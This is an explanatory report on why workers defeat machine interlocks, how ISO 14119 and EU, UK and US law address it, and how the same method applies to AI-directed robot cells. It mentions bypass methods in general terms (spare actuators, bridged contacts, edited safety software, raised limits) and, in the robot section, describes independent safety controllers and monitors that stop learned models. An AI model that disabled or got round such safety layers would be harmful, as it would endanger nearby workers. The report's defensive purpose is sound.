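The 2013 edition dealt with trapped keys in the same table as other interlocks. A note allowed coded actuators as a sufficient measure if the number of trapped-key devices on the site was known and the coding was at least medium. If the code was marked on the devices, each also needed a different code. Marking helps people return a key to the right lock, but it also makes duplicates easier to find.

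In the 2024 edition, the measures for trapped keys include subclauses on key retention and key reproduction. The 2021 ISO draft also had one on key coding. According to Fortress Safety's *The New Edition of ISO 14119* (2024), the new annex on trapped keys now covers coding, to stop two interlocks from unintentionally sharing a key. The standard requires that keys not be easy to reproduce and that keys and interlocks be clearly marked. Fortress sells trapped-key systems and advertises more than 200,000 key cuts, which would put its keys well into the high coding level, although SHP places trapped keys in the medium level.

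IBF adds that every trapped-key system now needs a key transfer plan, which describes the path of each key from one device to the next. The plan would help a designer find a point where someone could hold two keys that should never be free at the same time.

ETEM Test's principles for testing these measures require that each key fit only its own lock and come out only in its assigned position. Neither a locksmith nor someone with hand tools should be able to copy it. Testers then try to defeat the locks by hand with readily available objects and without a deep understanding of how the components work. They may use two similar objects together if the design makes that an obvious possibility. They may not use objects made specially for the purpose with tools, in more than one step. For key-operated switches and bolt locks, the testers repeat the attempt after at least 200,000 operating cycles,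 since a worn lock may accept objects that a new one would not.

A maintenance electrician who has worked on the same machine for ten years understands the components much better than the tester is supposed to. A certificate therefore shows that the system resists casual attempts to defeat it, but is weaker evidence that it resists skilled ones.

High coding makes no difference if a spare key hangs on an open hook in the supervisor's office. ETEM Test requires the instructions to warn that spare keys and actuators make defeat easy, and to state that the company must control who can get them, which leaves an important part of the protection to the employer.

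### Whether hardening moves the problem elsewhere

Fortress Safety objects that making interlocks harder to defeat does not solve the problem, which "just moves elsewhere". Fortress offers no data, and nobody seems to have tracked machines before and after their switches were hardened. The objection is still plausible where people need to defeat the interlock to do the job. On the machining centre that reworked moulds, a riveted tag with a unique code would not have helped the operator find the zero point. The company would have had to give up the work, buy a suitable operating mode or get around the interlock some other way.

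The other ways of bypassing an interlock, editing the control software and bridging the contacts, may be worse because they may both fall outside the standard's definition of defeat and are harder to spot than a tongue in a switch. If switches become harder to defeat but the machines remain awkward to use, these methods could become more common while visible defeats decline, which would make the problem look smaller than it is.

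Some incentive to defeat an interlock almost always remains, even if it is only a few seconds saved. If designers had to remove every incentive before making interlocks harder to defeat, they would hardly ever reach the second step, and people would keep defeating interlocks for small gains wherever it took only a minute and a spare actuator tongue.

Hardening works best against these small incentives. In the earlier example, defeating the interlock saved 10 minutes per shift on the original machine, but only 40 seconds after the designer had reduced the jams and shortened the restart. Suppose hardening increases the time needed to defeat the interlock from 12 minutes to two hours. On the original machine, the person recovers the two hours in 12 shifts, so the defeat is still worthwhile. On the improved machine, recovering them takes 180 shifts, so few people would bother.

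The same hardware is therefore much more effective on a machine that is already convenient to use, which supports the procedure's order of addressing the incentive before the switch. A designer who has only hardened the switch should expect determined attempts to defeat it.

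## Who checks the result, and how well the duty has been enforced

For most machines, nobody outside the manufacturer has to check whether the designer assessed the incentive to defeat an interlock. The manufacturer checks its own work and declares that the machine complies with the law. The buyer can test the machine before paying for it, and the employer then has to keep the machine's safeguards working. Public authorities examine only some machines.

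### The manufacturer's declaration

The EU's Machinery Directive applies to machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces it the next day. There is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the two, according to DGUV's web page *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

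The manufacturer still assesses the risks, designs the machine accordingly, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Special procedures apply to some products, including manually loaded metal presses, plastics-moulding machines and the power-operated interlocked guards made for them. Metalworking lathes and machining centres are not among these products, so the maker of the lathe in the earlier examples can declare that the machine complies without asking an outside body.

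Trade unions object to self-declaration. In a May 2022 press release, *Machine injuries increase after cut to safety checks*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) blames a 2006 decision to drop third-party checks for a rise in machine accidents from 75,255 in 2014 to 80,326 in 2019. The figures are weak evidence for this. Accidents in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands rose by 13,838, nearly three times the EU-wide increase. Outside the six countries that ETUC lists, accidents fell by 19%, from 47,000 to 37,913, although manufacturers there had to follow the same directive. The counts also begin eight years after the decision and include accidents from all causes.

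Examinations of the machines themselves give a better reason for doubt. *Sichere Maschinen von Anfang an* (Blümcke, 2022), a set of slides from the German insurer for the food industry, presents a study in which the insurer's testing body checked whether machines deserved their CE marks. The study apparently found defects in at least 76% of them. Some of the defects were slight or purely formal, and one can't apply the figure to machines in general without knowing how the testers chose these ones. The study also had no category for the incentive to defeat a safeguard, so a lathe door that blocks the view might have been counted as an ergonomic defect or not counted at all.

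The same testing body found fewer accidents and fewer safety complaints with machines that had passed a test, and put the overall benefit at a factor of 13. Part of the difference is probably due to selection, since a manufacturer who volunteers for an outside test is likely to be more careful than average.

### A record that the incentive was assessed

The Machinery Regulation requires the technical documentation to list the legal requirements that apply to the machine and describe the protective measures that meet each one. It does not mention the incentive to defeat a safeguard. A manufacturer who follows ISO 14119 has to assess that incentive, but one who doesn't could produce a file with every required heading without listing the tasks people do behind the guard.

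For the lathe, a convincing record would include:

- the tasks that people do behind the door, such as polishing, with the speed each one needs
- the operating modes in which they do them
- the rating of each benefit, and the name and job of the person who gave it
- the design changes considered, with the reason for rejecting any of them
- a second set of ratings after the changes
- any incentive that remained, and the measures against defeat chosen because of it

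The dates would be at least as informative as the ratings, because an assessment completed a week before delivery can't have influenced the size of the window or the speed limit in setting mode. The second set of ratings would show whether the new mode was useful for the job. An exported report from DGUV's web application could supply the ratings, but the manufacturer would have to add the rejected alternatives.

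The manufacturer has to give buyers the instructions and the declaration of conformity. A declaration that names ISO 14119 shows only that the manufacturer claims to have followed it. The manufacturer doesn't have to give buyers the technical documentation, but must keep it available to the authorities for at least ten years. A machine may run for 20 years or more, so someone investigating an accident in its second decade may find that the documentation no longer exists.

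### What following the standard proves

ISO 14119 is voluntary, but following it can make compliance easier to prove. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong with the machine.

For part of 2026 it was uncertain whether the new edition would get this status. IBF Solutions reported in August that a lawsuit by ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, was blocking the citation of new ISO standards. The lawsuit sought to stop the EU from making harmonised standards available free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) resolved this for the Directive on 7 September by citing EN ISO 14119:2025 and its June 2026 amendment. The decision adds the new edition without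 deleting the 2013 one, so a manufacturer can apparently rely on either until 20 January 2027.

The presumption covers only the requirements listed in a table at the front of the European edition. BSI's *BS EN ISO 14119:2025+A11:2026 Safety of machinery* (2026), the British version, contains the amended table. The table links clause 8, on the motivation to defeat, to three requirements of the Directive. It omits two other requirements that matter for defeat.

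| Requirement | Subject | Linked to clause 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | foreseeable misuse and the order of protective measures | yes |
| 1.4.2.2 | interlocked movable guards | yes |
| 1.6.1 | maintenance | yes |
| 1.4.1 | general rules for safeguards, including that they must not be easy to bypass | not in the table |
| 1.2.5 | selection of operating modes | not in the table |

The absence of 1.4.1 is surprising, because it contains the Directive's most direct rule against defeat. If an authority objects that a switch on the lathe's door is too easy to bypass, the manufacturer can't rely on ISO 14119 for a presumption of conformity on this point and has to explain why the switch is good enough. The omission may make little practical difference, because the standard would still be useful evidence of accepted practice, and 1.1.2 already requires manufacturers to prevent abnormal use that would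 create a risk.

A possible reason for the omission is that 1.4.1 also covers matters that other standards deal with, such as a guard's strength and its distance from the danger. But the committee could have used the table's remarks column to limit the link to bypassing.

ISO 14119's lack of a link to 1.2.5 is more relevant to the incentive to defeat interlocks. A manufacturer who adds an operating mode to remove that incentive can't rely on ISO 14119 to show that the mode is safe. Standards for particular kinds of machine may fill the gap, though the lathe standards did not at the time of the 2006 study.

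The table also omits Annex G, which gives guidance on rating the incentive to defeat an interlock. Only normative clauses can give rise to the presumption of conformity, so a manufacturer does not lose that presumption by using another method to assess the incentive.

### What changes on 20 January 2027

The Commission's September 2026 decision also repeals the Directive's entire list of standards from 20 January 2027. The presumption works the same way under the new law, as the Commission explains in its request for new standards, but it needs a new list of standards.

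According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission expected to publish the first list before the end of the year. The list would include most of the standards cited under the Directive, some with restrictions where the Regulation has added requirements. IBF thinks EN ISO 14119 will probably be one of the restricted standards. In early December, about six weeks before the Regulation applies, a manufacturer planning a delivery for late January should check whether the list has been published. Without it, ISO 14119 would still be good technical advice but would not give a presumption of conformity.

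The core rules on defeat have hardly changed. Safeguards still must not be "easy to by-pass or render non-operational", and the four conditions for running a machine with a guard open are the same as before.

Apart from its rules on machine learning, the Machinery Regulation mainly adds requirements on changes to software, which ISO's definition of defeat probably does not cover. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and of any change to it or its configuration. The control system must also be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload.

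Such records could reveal that someone has edited the safety program. The Regulation reserves the five-year log for showing an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so an employer might not be allowed to use it to check on its own technicians. The separate duty to collect evidence of software changes has no such restriction. Neither record would reveal that someone had bridged the switch's contacts with a wire, because that doesn't change the software.

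The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification", which matters to companies that want to retrofit an operating mode. A change counts as one only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. This supports DGUV's view that adding a mode that lowers the risk is not normally a substantial modification.

EU countries may not block the sale of a machine for meeting the Directive rather than the Regulation if its manufacturer placed it on the market before 20 January 2027. A lathe from 2015 with a useless setting mode will not become illegal to resell for that reason alone, and its owner has to deal with the incentive to defeat its interlocks.

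### The buyer's specification and acceptance

German employers have to begin their risk assessment before they choose a machine. According to DGUV, they should look for a design that creates as little incentive as possible to defeat its safeguards. The results of the assessment belong in the purchase specification, along with every task people will do at the machine, including setting, changing workpieces, cleaning and fault finding.

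The manufacturer of a custom-built machine responds with its own specification, which has to describe the safeguards. DGUV recommends that the company's safety specialist and the machine's future operators review this specification or, for a standard machine, the competing offers. The setter might notice then that the lathe's setting mode is too slow, while changing the order still costs little.

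DGUV notes that safeguards are often not all active while a machine is being commissioned, so a successful test run on delivery may show only that the machine works with some of them off. A better acceptance test would be for the buyer's own setter to do the most awkward jobs with every interlock working, before the buyer makes the final payment. On the lathe, trying to polish a workpiece would have exposed the problem within minutes. The buyer has no automatic right to see the manufacturer's assessment of the incentive to defeat interlocks, but could require it in the contract.

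A dealer has duties too, particularly when it imports a machine into Europe. DGUV expects the dealer to make sure the machine has its documents and no obvious defects, and it counts an easily bypassed safeguard as an obvious defect. Under the Machinery Regulation, an importer has to make sure the manufacturer has assessed the machine's conformity and compiled the technical documentation. This is mostly a check that the papers exist, and an importer could complete it without trying to set up a job on the machine.

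The buyer is in the best position to insist on a workable machine, because it knows the work and has not yet paid. But DGUV observes that cost often takes priority over safety when machines are sold, and small companies are the least likely to consider interlock defeat when buying.

### The employer's checks in service

Once the machine is in use, German rules forbid anyone to defeat its safeguards and require the employer to restore any that someone has defeated. Operators have to correct defects they find, or report them if they can't. DGUV tells employers to find out why a safeguard was defeated by talking to the people involved without assigning blame. Removing the spare tongue from the lathe's switch will solve the problem only until the next job if the setter has no other way to see the tool.

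The employer should then change the machine, with the manufacturer's help if necessary, and train operators in the new arrangement. DGUV recommends spot checks and repeated inspections over the long term to find out whether the change worked.

How often to check depends on how long each defeat lasts. Suppose someone defeats the lathe's interlock on one shift in ten and restores it afterwards. One unannounced check on a randomly chosen shift has a 10% chance of finding the defeat. The chance that at least one of n checks finds it is:

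1 − 0.9ⁿ

Twelve monthly checks would have about a 72% chance of finding it, and 52 weekly checks would have a chance of over 99%. The calculation assumes that the checks cover all shifts. If the safety specialist works only days and the defeats happen at night, no number of daytime checks will find them.

Managers also have to make clear that they will not tolerate anyone defeating interlocks. Two-thirds of respondents to the later German survey considered this particularly effective, according to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French occupational-risk body.

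Manufacturers often don't hear what employers learn about defeated safeguards. DGUV describes a vicious circle in which a company tolerates a defeated safeguard because nothing has happened, nobody complains to the manufacturer, and the designer sees no reason to change the next model. However, German liability law requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use, which DGUV takes to include watching for defeated safeguards.

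Service technicians could notice when a model's safeguards are often defeated, because they see the same model in many companies. DGUV wants a technician who finds a defeated safeguard to restore it if possible, record it in the service report, have the customer countersign, and inform the manufacturer. The procedure is sensible, but technicians have reason to avoid it because the customer who must sign is also paying for the visit, and because some technicians defeat safeguards themselves.

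### Market surveillance and labour inspection

Market surveillance authorities oversee the product and the companies that sell it, while labour inspectors oversee the workplace and the employer. A labour inspector is therefore likely to find a spare tongue in a switch, but will usually just make the employer remove it. The manufacturer finds out only if someone passes the case on.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a market surveillance authority has to evaluate a machine if it has sufficient reason to believe the machine presents a risk. If the machine breaks the rules, the authority requires the manufacturer to correct it within a reasonable period. If the manufacturer does not, the authority has to restrict or ban its sale or have it withdrawn or recalled, and inform the other EU countries. Since July 2023, these procedures have also applied to machines made under the Directive.

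An authority could use several of these rules to act against a manufacturer whose machine gives people a reason to defeat its interlocks. It could argue that the manufacturer ignored foreseeable misuse, or that the guard does not allow essential work such as changing tools, when the Regulation requires guards to allow such work where possible. It could also ask for the technical documentation and object if the risk assessment is incomplete. An incomplete assessment would be the simplest case to prove, but the manufacturer might be able to end the case by supplying the missing pages without changing the guard.

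The lathe in the 2006 study had a speed limit that came from the standards. The Regulation provides for such cases in two ways, either of which could improve both the machine and the standard. An authority that restricts a machine must state whether the fault comes from a shortcoming in the harmonised standard. It can also require changes to a machine that meets all the legal requirements but still presents a risk.

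Noticing the problem is harder. A new lathe with a reliable switch and a solid door looks safe at a trade fair, and an inspector would have to know about polishing and scratching to see what is wrong with it. The evidence is in the workshops that use the lathe and usually becomes public only after an accident.

EU countries must also set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. This obligation has applied only since 20 October 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect of the new penalties.

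### The United Kingdom and the United States

Great Britain has its own version of the EU system. According to BSI, the standard supports compliance there only if the government designates it, while in Northern Ireland the links to EU law still apply. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 place a similar duty on employers, requiring that guards and protection devices at work not be easy to bypass or disable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places general duties on those who design and make equipment for use at work, and makes it an offence for anyone to interfere intentionally or recklessly with safety equipment. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can therefore act against the manufacturer, the employer or the operator.

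HSE's experience suggests that enforcement against employers has limited effect. *Machinery interlock standard changes* (Dyson, 2015), an article by a manager at the testing company TÜV SÜD, summarises HSE research on computer-controlled machine tools. HSE found that defeated interlocks were a common problem in small and medium-sized engineering companies and often recurred in the same companies. Some anecdotal evidence suggested that operators kept defeating interlocks even after enforcement action.

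One would expect this if inspectors had the interlock restored but left the reason for defeating it in place. It could also be that the companies were badly managed in general, or that the penalties were too small to matter. HSE hoped its research would improve the design and purchase of machines as well as operators' behaviour, which suggests that it did not see the problem as one of discipline alone.

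In the United States, the federal safety agency OSHA regulates employers. Its general rule on machine guarding requires them to protect operators from dangerous parts, and is regularly among the rules it cites most. Those citations don't measure how often interlocks are defeated, because they also cover missing and inadequate guards. Manufacturers of industrial machines have no federal equivalent of the CE declaration to sign, so an American designer usually follows ISO 14119 only if a customer asks for it or the machine will also be sold in Europe.

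American machine manufacturers are more likely to be sued by an injured worker than pursued by a regulator. Workers' compensation generally prevents employees from suing their employer, so the manufacturer is the obvious defendant.

### Who has been held responsible

In the clearest criminal case, an apprentice died at a German glass-grinding machine after someone had removed its light barrier, a device that stops the machine when a person interrupts a beam. DGUV reports that a court convicted the employer's management of causing the death through gross negligence, because it had tolerated the removal, and imposed a prison sentence and a fine. People in maintenance and production management also received fines. The trial was in the news in September 2013.

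The managers were punished for tolerating the defeat of a safeguard. DGUV's account does not mention the machine's manufacturer or explain why someone removed the light barrier, so it is unclear whether the machine's design gave operators a reason to remove it. The case also falls outside ISO 14119, which does not cover light barriers, though the employer's duty is the same for any safeguard.

DGUV warns that manufacturers can face criminal charges too. It considers the lack of a suitable setting mode a design defect for which the manufacturer is responsible. It also writes that both companies may have to answer for a machine that lacks a suitable mode for fault finding. But the only conviction it describes is of the glass company's management.

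An American civil case came closer to testing a manufacturer's responsibility for the incentive to defeat a safeguard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980, the owner of a plastics-moulding machine had cut a hole in the safety gate to suit its production process. An operator injured his hand in the machine, and there was evidence that the manufacturer had known about the hole. The court nevertheless ruled that a manufacturer is not liable when a buyer's alteration destroys a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. It did not expect manufacturers to design safety features that nobody could get around.

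The ruling is almost the reverse of the European rule, which requires manufacturers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The ruling applied only in New York, and courts in some other states have been more willing to hold manufacturers liable for foreseeable alterations. It also concerned compensation after an injury, whereas a European authority can act before anyone is hurt.

A prosecutor can more easily prove that managers tolerated a missing or defeated safeguard than that a machine's design gave operators a reason to defeat it. In the glass-grinding case, the barrier was missing and the managers had tolerated this. To hold a manufacturer responsible for creating an incentive to defeat a safeguard, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator needed to do the task, that the machine made it impossible or unreasonably slow with the safeguard working, and that a better design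 was available at the time. The manufacturer could reply that the buyer never mentioned the task, and a vague purchase specification would support that defence.

The best evidence against a manufacturer would be its own risk assessment, which gives designers a reason to leave tasks out. If a designer honestly rates the incentive to defeat an interlock as high and the company sells the machine unchanged, the assessment shows that the company knew about the problem. Leaving the task off the list avoids creating that record. An authority could reduce this advantage by treating the omission of an obvious task, such as setting or clearing faults, as a defect in the assessment.

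## Applying the procedure to people who work around AI-directed robots

In an AI-directed robot, a learned model chooses the tasks or movements that a fixed program would otherwise set. Such a robot can have the same fence and door switch as a lathe. But current models often fail at some factory jobs, and each failure may lead someone to open the door. Engineers also keep working on the model after installation, and some can change a limit in software without touching a switch.

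### How a current cell works

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting one of these models to a packing job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two UR7e robot arms had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, put it into a cardboard box and press it down so that the box would close. Cameras on the arms and the frame supplied the images, and an industrial computer in the cell ran the model.

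The command usually passes through several layers before the arm moves. The model proposes a movement, ordinary software may cap the arm's speed or steer it away from obstacles, and the robot's main controller drives the motors. A separate safety controller, which is simpler and doesn't depend on the model, stops or limits the robot when someone opens the door or presses the emergency stop.

An experiment in *SentryVLA* (2026) shows why the last layer has to be separate. A learned model controlling a UR5 arm tried to reach an object placed beyond the arm's range. The arm kept going until its built-in safety system triggered a protective stop. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, concludes that factories can't use these models as unconstrained controllers and must combine them with certified safety mechanisms.

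The humanoid robot Digit also has a safety controller separate from its main control system. According to *Built for the Real World*, an account by Digit's manufacturer, Agility Robotics, this onboard controller steps in if the main system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Every Digit the company has deployed still works behind physical barriers. The next generation is meant to share a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers.

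### What ISO 14119 covers in the cell

ISO limits the standard to interlocking devices associated with guards, so it applies directly only to the door. A designer could use the same method for the other safeguards by asking who would gain from a bypass, removing the reason for it, and making the bypass harder if some reason remains.

| Safeguard | A way to bypass it | ISO 14119 |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocked door | hold a spare actuator against the switch | applies directly |
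| Scanner or light-curtain zone | shrink the zone or mute the sensor | method only |
| Speed or force limit in the safety controller | raise the limit | method only |
| Software filter on the model's commands | switch off the filter | method only |

Borrowing the method gives no presumption of conformity for the last three, which have their own standards. The method matters more as barriers disappear. If a future Digit works without a fence, ISO 14119 will have no guard to apply to, but people will have the same reasons to get rid of annoying stops.

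The software filter is probably the easiest of the four to bypass. The remote-control software at Siemens, for example, included collision avoidance for safety. Such software often runs on an ordinary computer, where an engineer might disable it by changing one line. Safety controllers, by contrast, usually protect their settings with a password and a checksum, a number that changes if anyone alters the configuration.

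### Who goes into the cell, and what they gain

An AI-directed robot needs the usual cleaning and maintenance. It also adds at least five tasks to the designer's list.

| Task | Who does it | Gain from defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing failed grasps | operator | no stop and restart for each failure |
| Resetting the scene | operator or test staff | more attempts per hour |
| Collecting demonstrations | person steering the robot, helper in the cell | more recordings, a closer view |
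| Remote takeover | operator in another room | no need to wait for someone on site |
| Testing a new model | engineer | fewer interrupted tests, higher speed or force |

Failed grasps can be very common. For their final evaluation, Zhu and colleagues had the robot empty a bin of 30 bags, with up to a minute for each attempt. In the two of three trials that used fully scrambled bags, 65% of failures left some of the contents on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up several bags at once. Each bag was removed at the end of the attempt even if the robot had failed, so someone had to deal with it after a failure.

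The paper does not give the success rate, which fell short of expectations. In the last trial, one type of error occurred in 7.7% of failed attempts. With at most 30 attempts, that percentage can only mean 1 of 13 failures or 2 of 26, so the robot failed at least 43% of the time. This was a two-week trial of one difficult job, and robots in regular production presumably do much better.

Resetting means putting the objects back in a suitable starting arrangement. In *Habilis-β* (2026), a humanoid packed objects from two bins for an hour. When an attempt timed out or had to end early, the operator clicked a button and the software recorded the type of intervention. The next attempt began after a reset. Staff also refilled the bins if they were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row.

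Demonstrations create an even larger incentive to defeat an interlock. The Siemens team recorded 2,535 on site, steering the arms with a virtual-reality headset, in about ten hours, or 14 seconds each. If a door interlock added 50 seconds to each demonstration, as in the earlier jam example, it would add 35 hours. Opening the door only after every tenth demonstration would reduce this to three and a half hours, which is still a lot in a two-week visit. Zhu and colleagues do not describe the cell's guards, so the calculation only illustrates the pressure on such a team.

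In 242 of these recordings, the team taught the robot to recover from mistakes, such as a failed grasp. A person first steered the robot into the mistake. The team would prefer to let the model fail by itself and then have a person take over, because staged failures may differ from real ones. That person would have to watch the robot closely while the model is in control.

During remote takeover, the person who gains from a bypass may not be the person in danger. For example, an operator in another building might override a stop to avoid making a phone call, and so endanger a cleaner behind the robot. The operator may also have a poor view of the scene. Zhu and colleagues traced many of the model's failures to cameras that did not show the objects properly, and a person relying on the same cameras would have the same problem.

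Engineers testing a model want uninterrupted attempts, because a safety stop can make an otherwise successful attempt fail. The Siemens team required 70% success before it moved on to harder conditions. An engineer with a target like this and a short visit has a reason to change the safety limits, though nothing suggests that the Siemens team did so.

### What an intervention rate measures

Researchers increasingly report how often people have to help a robot, and these figures could improve the assessment of the incentive to defeat an interlock. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as an average over N runs, each lasting T time steps:

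intervention rate = (1/N) × Σ (time steps with an intervention / T)

An intervention can be a stop or a request for help. Because the formula counts time, one 100-second intervention gives the same rate as ten 10-second interventions. The ten are much worse for someone at an interlocked door, since each may require its own stop and restart. The rate also doesn't distinguish help given through a screen from help that requires someone to enter the cell. A designer needs to know how many times people enter the cell per shift, why, and for how long.

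### The procedure on a packing cell

Suppose a company builds a similar packing cell with a fence, one interlocked door and a remote-control station outside. In the first step, the designer mounts the switch properly and puts the restart button where the person pressing it can see the whole cell.

The next step is to assess the incentive for each task. If the robot fails in 43% of attempts, and each failure requires an entry that takes 60 seconds with the interlock and 10 without it, defeating the interlock saves 43 × 50 = 2,150 seconds, or about 36 minutes, per 100 attempts. At a failure rate of 1%, it saves 50 seconds. A better model therefore removes much of the incentive, just as reducing jams does on other machines. But the failure rate can rise again after an update or a change of packaging.

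The designer then looks for ways to reduce the need to enter. A reject outlet could deliver badly packed boxes to a table outside the fence, and a drawer could let staff refill the bin without opening the door. If the outlet handled 29 of the 43 failures and a faster restart cut each remaining entry to 20 seconds, defeating the interlock would save only 10 seconds on each of the other 14, or 140 seconds per 100 attempts.

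Learned models may make the faster restart easier. A fixed program often has to return to a known position after someone opens the door, while a model that works from the current camera image may be able to continue from where it is. The designer can also prevent some needless stops, which gives people less reason to raise a limit. *SentryVLA* adds a monitor that pauses the arm when the model's internal state looks abnormal, so the robot waits for help without entering its protective stop. Other systems slow down as a person approaches or predict where the person will go.

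Testing needs its own operating mode, which is difficult to design. Robots have a manual mode with reduced speed, traditionally no more than 250 millimetres per second, in which a person holds an enabling device. An engineer could use this mode to check where the arm goes. But a model trained on faster demonstrations may behave differently at this speed, because a hanging bag swings less and the images change at a different pace. The engineer then has the same problem as the lathe operator whose setting mode allowed only 50 revolutions per minute. Testing at full speed behind a closed door, with extra cameras for the engineer, is better wherever the task allows it.

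For the remaining incentive at the door, a highly coded switch with a non-detachable tag would do. The software limits need a different kind of hardening. The company could:

- keep the safety settings out of reach of the accounts that engineers use to update the model
- require a second person to approve any change to a limit
- restore the normal limits automatically at the end of a test
- display the checksum of the safety settings at the cell, so that a supervisor can compare it with the approved one

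Remote takeover also calls for a key. ISO's definitions include a "personnel key", which a person takes from a trapped-key device and keeps to prevent an unexpected start. While the cleaner has the key, the remote operator can't start the robot, even if the cameras show an empty cell.

### Planned muting instead of improvised muting

A manufacturer may decide that some stops are unnecessary and let the control system suppress them. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (2026) describes autonomous forklifts that slow to a crawl or stop inside truck trailers because their sensors mistake the walls or cargo for obstacles. Cameras in the building check whether anyone is in the loading area. If the area is empty and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system mutes the forklift's own safeguards and reactivates them when a worker enters the area.

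This is an example of the third step of the procedure, because it removes a reason for staff to disable the sensors. It also makes the cameras part of the protection. Simple logic on a processor physically isolated from the AI determines when to mute the safeguards, but that logic relies on an AI system to detect people. A monitor restores the forklift's safeguards if, for example, a light fails or steam covers a lens. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, concludes that safety and productivity are "no longer in tension". That is too strong, because if the monitor often reacts to harmless changes in lighting, the forklifts will move very slowly again and staff will have a reason to bypass the new system.

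### Tasks that arrive after the sale

The procedure starts with a list of tasks, but nobody can complete that list for a general-purpose robot before it is sold. A lathe may get an unexpected job such as polishing, but its basic function stays the same. The owner of a robot with a learned model may buy it to pack cables and use it a year later to sort glass bottles, which means someone has to clear up broken glass by hand.

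Even a single task can change during installation. The Siemens team had wanted the robot to shake each bag to settle its contents, as a person would. Shaking was hard to demonstrate consistently and hard for the model to reproduce, so the robot instead lifted the bag, letting gravity help settle the contents, and used its second arm to push protruding parts into the box. An assessment based on the original plan would have covered the wrong movements.

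One answer is to list people's reasons for entering the cell rather than the robot's tasks. This list changes more slowly, because people will have to clear, refill, reset, demonstrate, test, clean and repair no matter what the robot is packing. The designer can assess each reason for entry using the heaviest, sharpest and most fragile objects the robot is allowed to handle. But the details still depend on the job. For example, a dropped bag may be able to wait until the next break, while a leaking bottle needs someone at once.

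### Bounded uses, reassessment and logs

The manufacturer can limit the robot to stated objects, tools, speeds and areas. Limits that the safety controller enforces, such as a maximum speed or a boundary the arm can't cross, are more dependable than limits stated only in the instructions. But the controller can't enforce every limit, because it usually can't detect whether the gripper is holding a cable or a knife. Buyers who paid for flexibility also have an incentive to ignore a narrow list of permitted uses. A workable list would let the owner add a task after a short assessment, with the manufacturer's help if the task needs new limits.

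Repeating the full assessment after every model update would be hard to sustain. The Siemens team collected three rounds of data in about two weeks and retrained the model after each. A full assessment each time would take up much of such a visit, and people would soon start copying the previous ratings. It would be more realistic to do a full assessment when the task, the objects, the gripper or a safety limit changes, and a short check after other updates.

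In the short check, people could do their most awkward tasks with every safeguard working while the company counts how often the robot needs help. A check of 30 attempts could easily miss a moderate change, such as a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10%, because a model that fails 10% of the time has an 18% chance of failing no more than once in 30 attempts. The company therefore has to keep counting after the robot returns to work.

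A useful log would record each stop and its cause, each door opening, each remote takeover, and each change to a limit with the name of the person who made it. Comparing these entries can reveal that someone has defeated an interlock. If the log records 40 dropped bags in a shift but only five door openings, either the bags are piling up or someone is going in with the interlock defeated. This comparison works for an AI-directed robot because its software often records failures already, whereas an ordinary machine may have no record of why someone needed to go in.

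An engineer who can edit both the limit and the log can hide a change from the comparison, so the log should go to a system the engineer doesn't control. Staff also need to know that reporting frequent entries will lead to a better reject outlet, not a reprimand. None of the three measures replaces the others, but logging is the one to start with, because logs supply the figures for reassessment and show when people have gone beyond the permitted uses.

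### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application or cell around it. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of Part 1, treats the robot as an incomplete machine because it is usable only once it has a gripper and a task. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

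According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard requires a mode selector that can be locked in each position, with each position allowing only one mode. An access code may replace the key. ANSI lists the usual modes as manual, automatic and remote. None is specifically for collecting demonstrations or testing a model, so the designer of an AI-directed cell has to decide which mode to use for each.

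Other changes are relevant to bypass through software. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. IDEC lists new sections in Part 2 on cybersecurity and on local control, remote control and a single point of control. A single point of control matters for remote takeover, where a person at the cell and a person elsewhere might both try to move the robot.

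Part 2 also sets default reliability levels, on a scale from a to e. IBF Solutions lists the defaults as level d for a protective stop, such as the one an interlocked door triggers, and level c for the emergency stop. A designer may depart from them after a more comprehensive risk assessment. These levels concern equipment failures, so a circuit at level d gives no protection if an engineer has legitimately loaded a configuration that ignores the door.

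### Humanoid robots

These standards suit humanoids poorly, because a robot that balances can fall over when it loses power. IEEE (2025), in a report on future standards for humanoids, finds that most existing robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. Agility Robotics used an earlier safety controller located outside the robot, and the robot fell if communication failed, which created a new risk. The company then moved the controller on board and added a stop that brings the robot to rest before cutting the power.

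Staff also have more incentive to defeat a safeguard if every stop might make an expensive robot fall, damaging it and leaving several people to lift it. A controlled stop therefore helps prevent defeat as well as falls.

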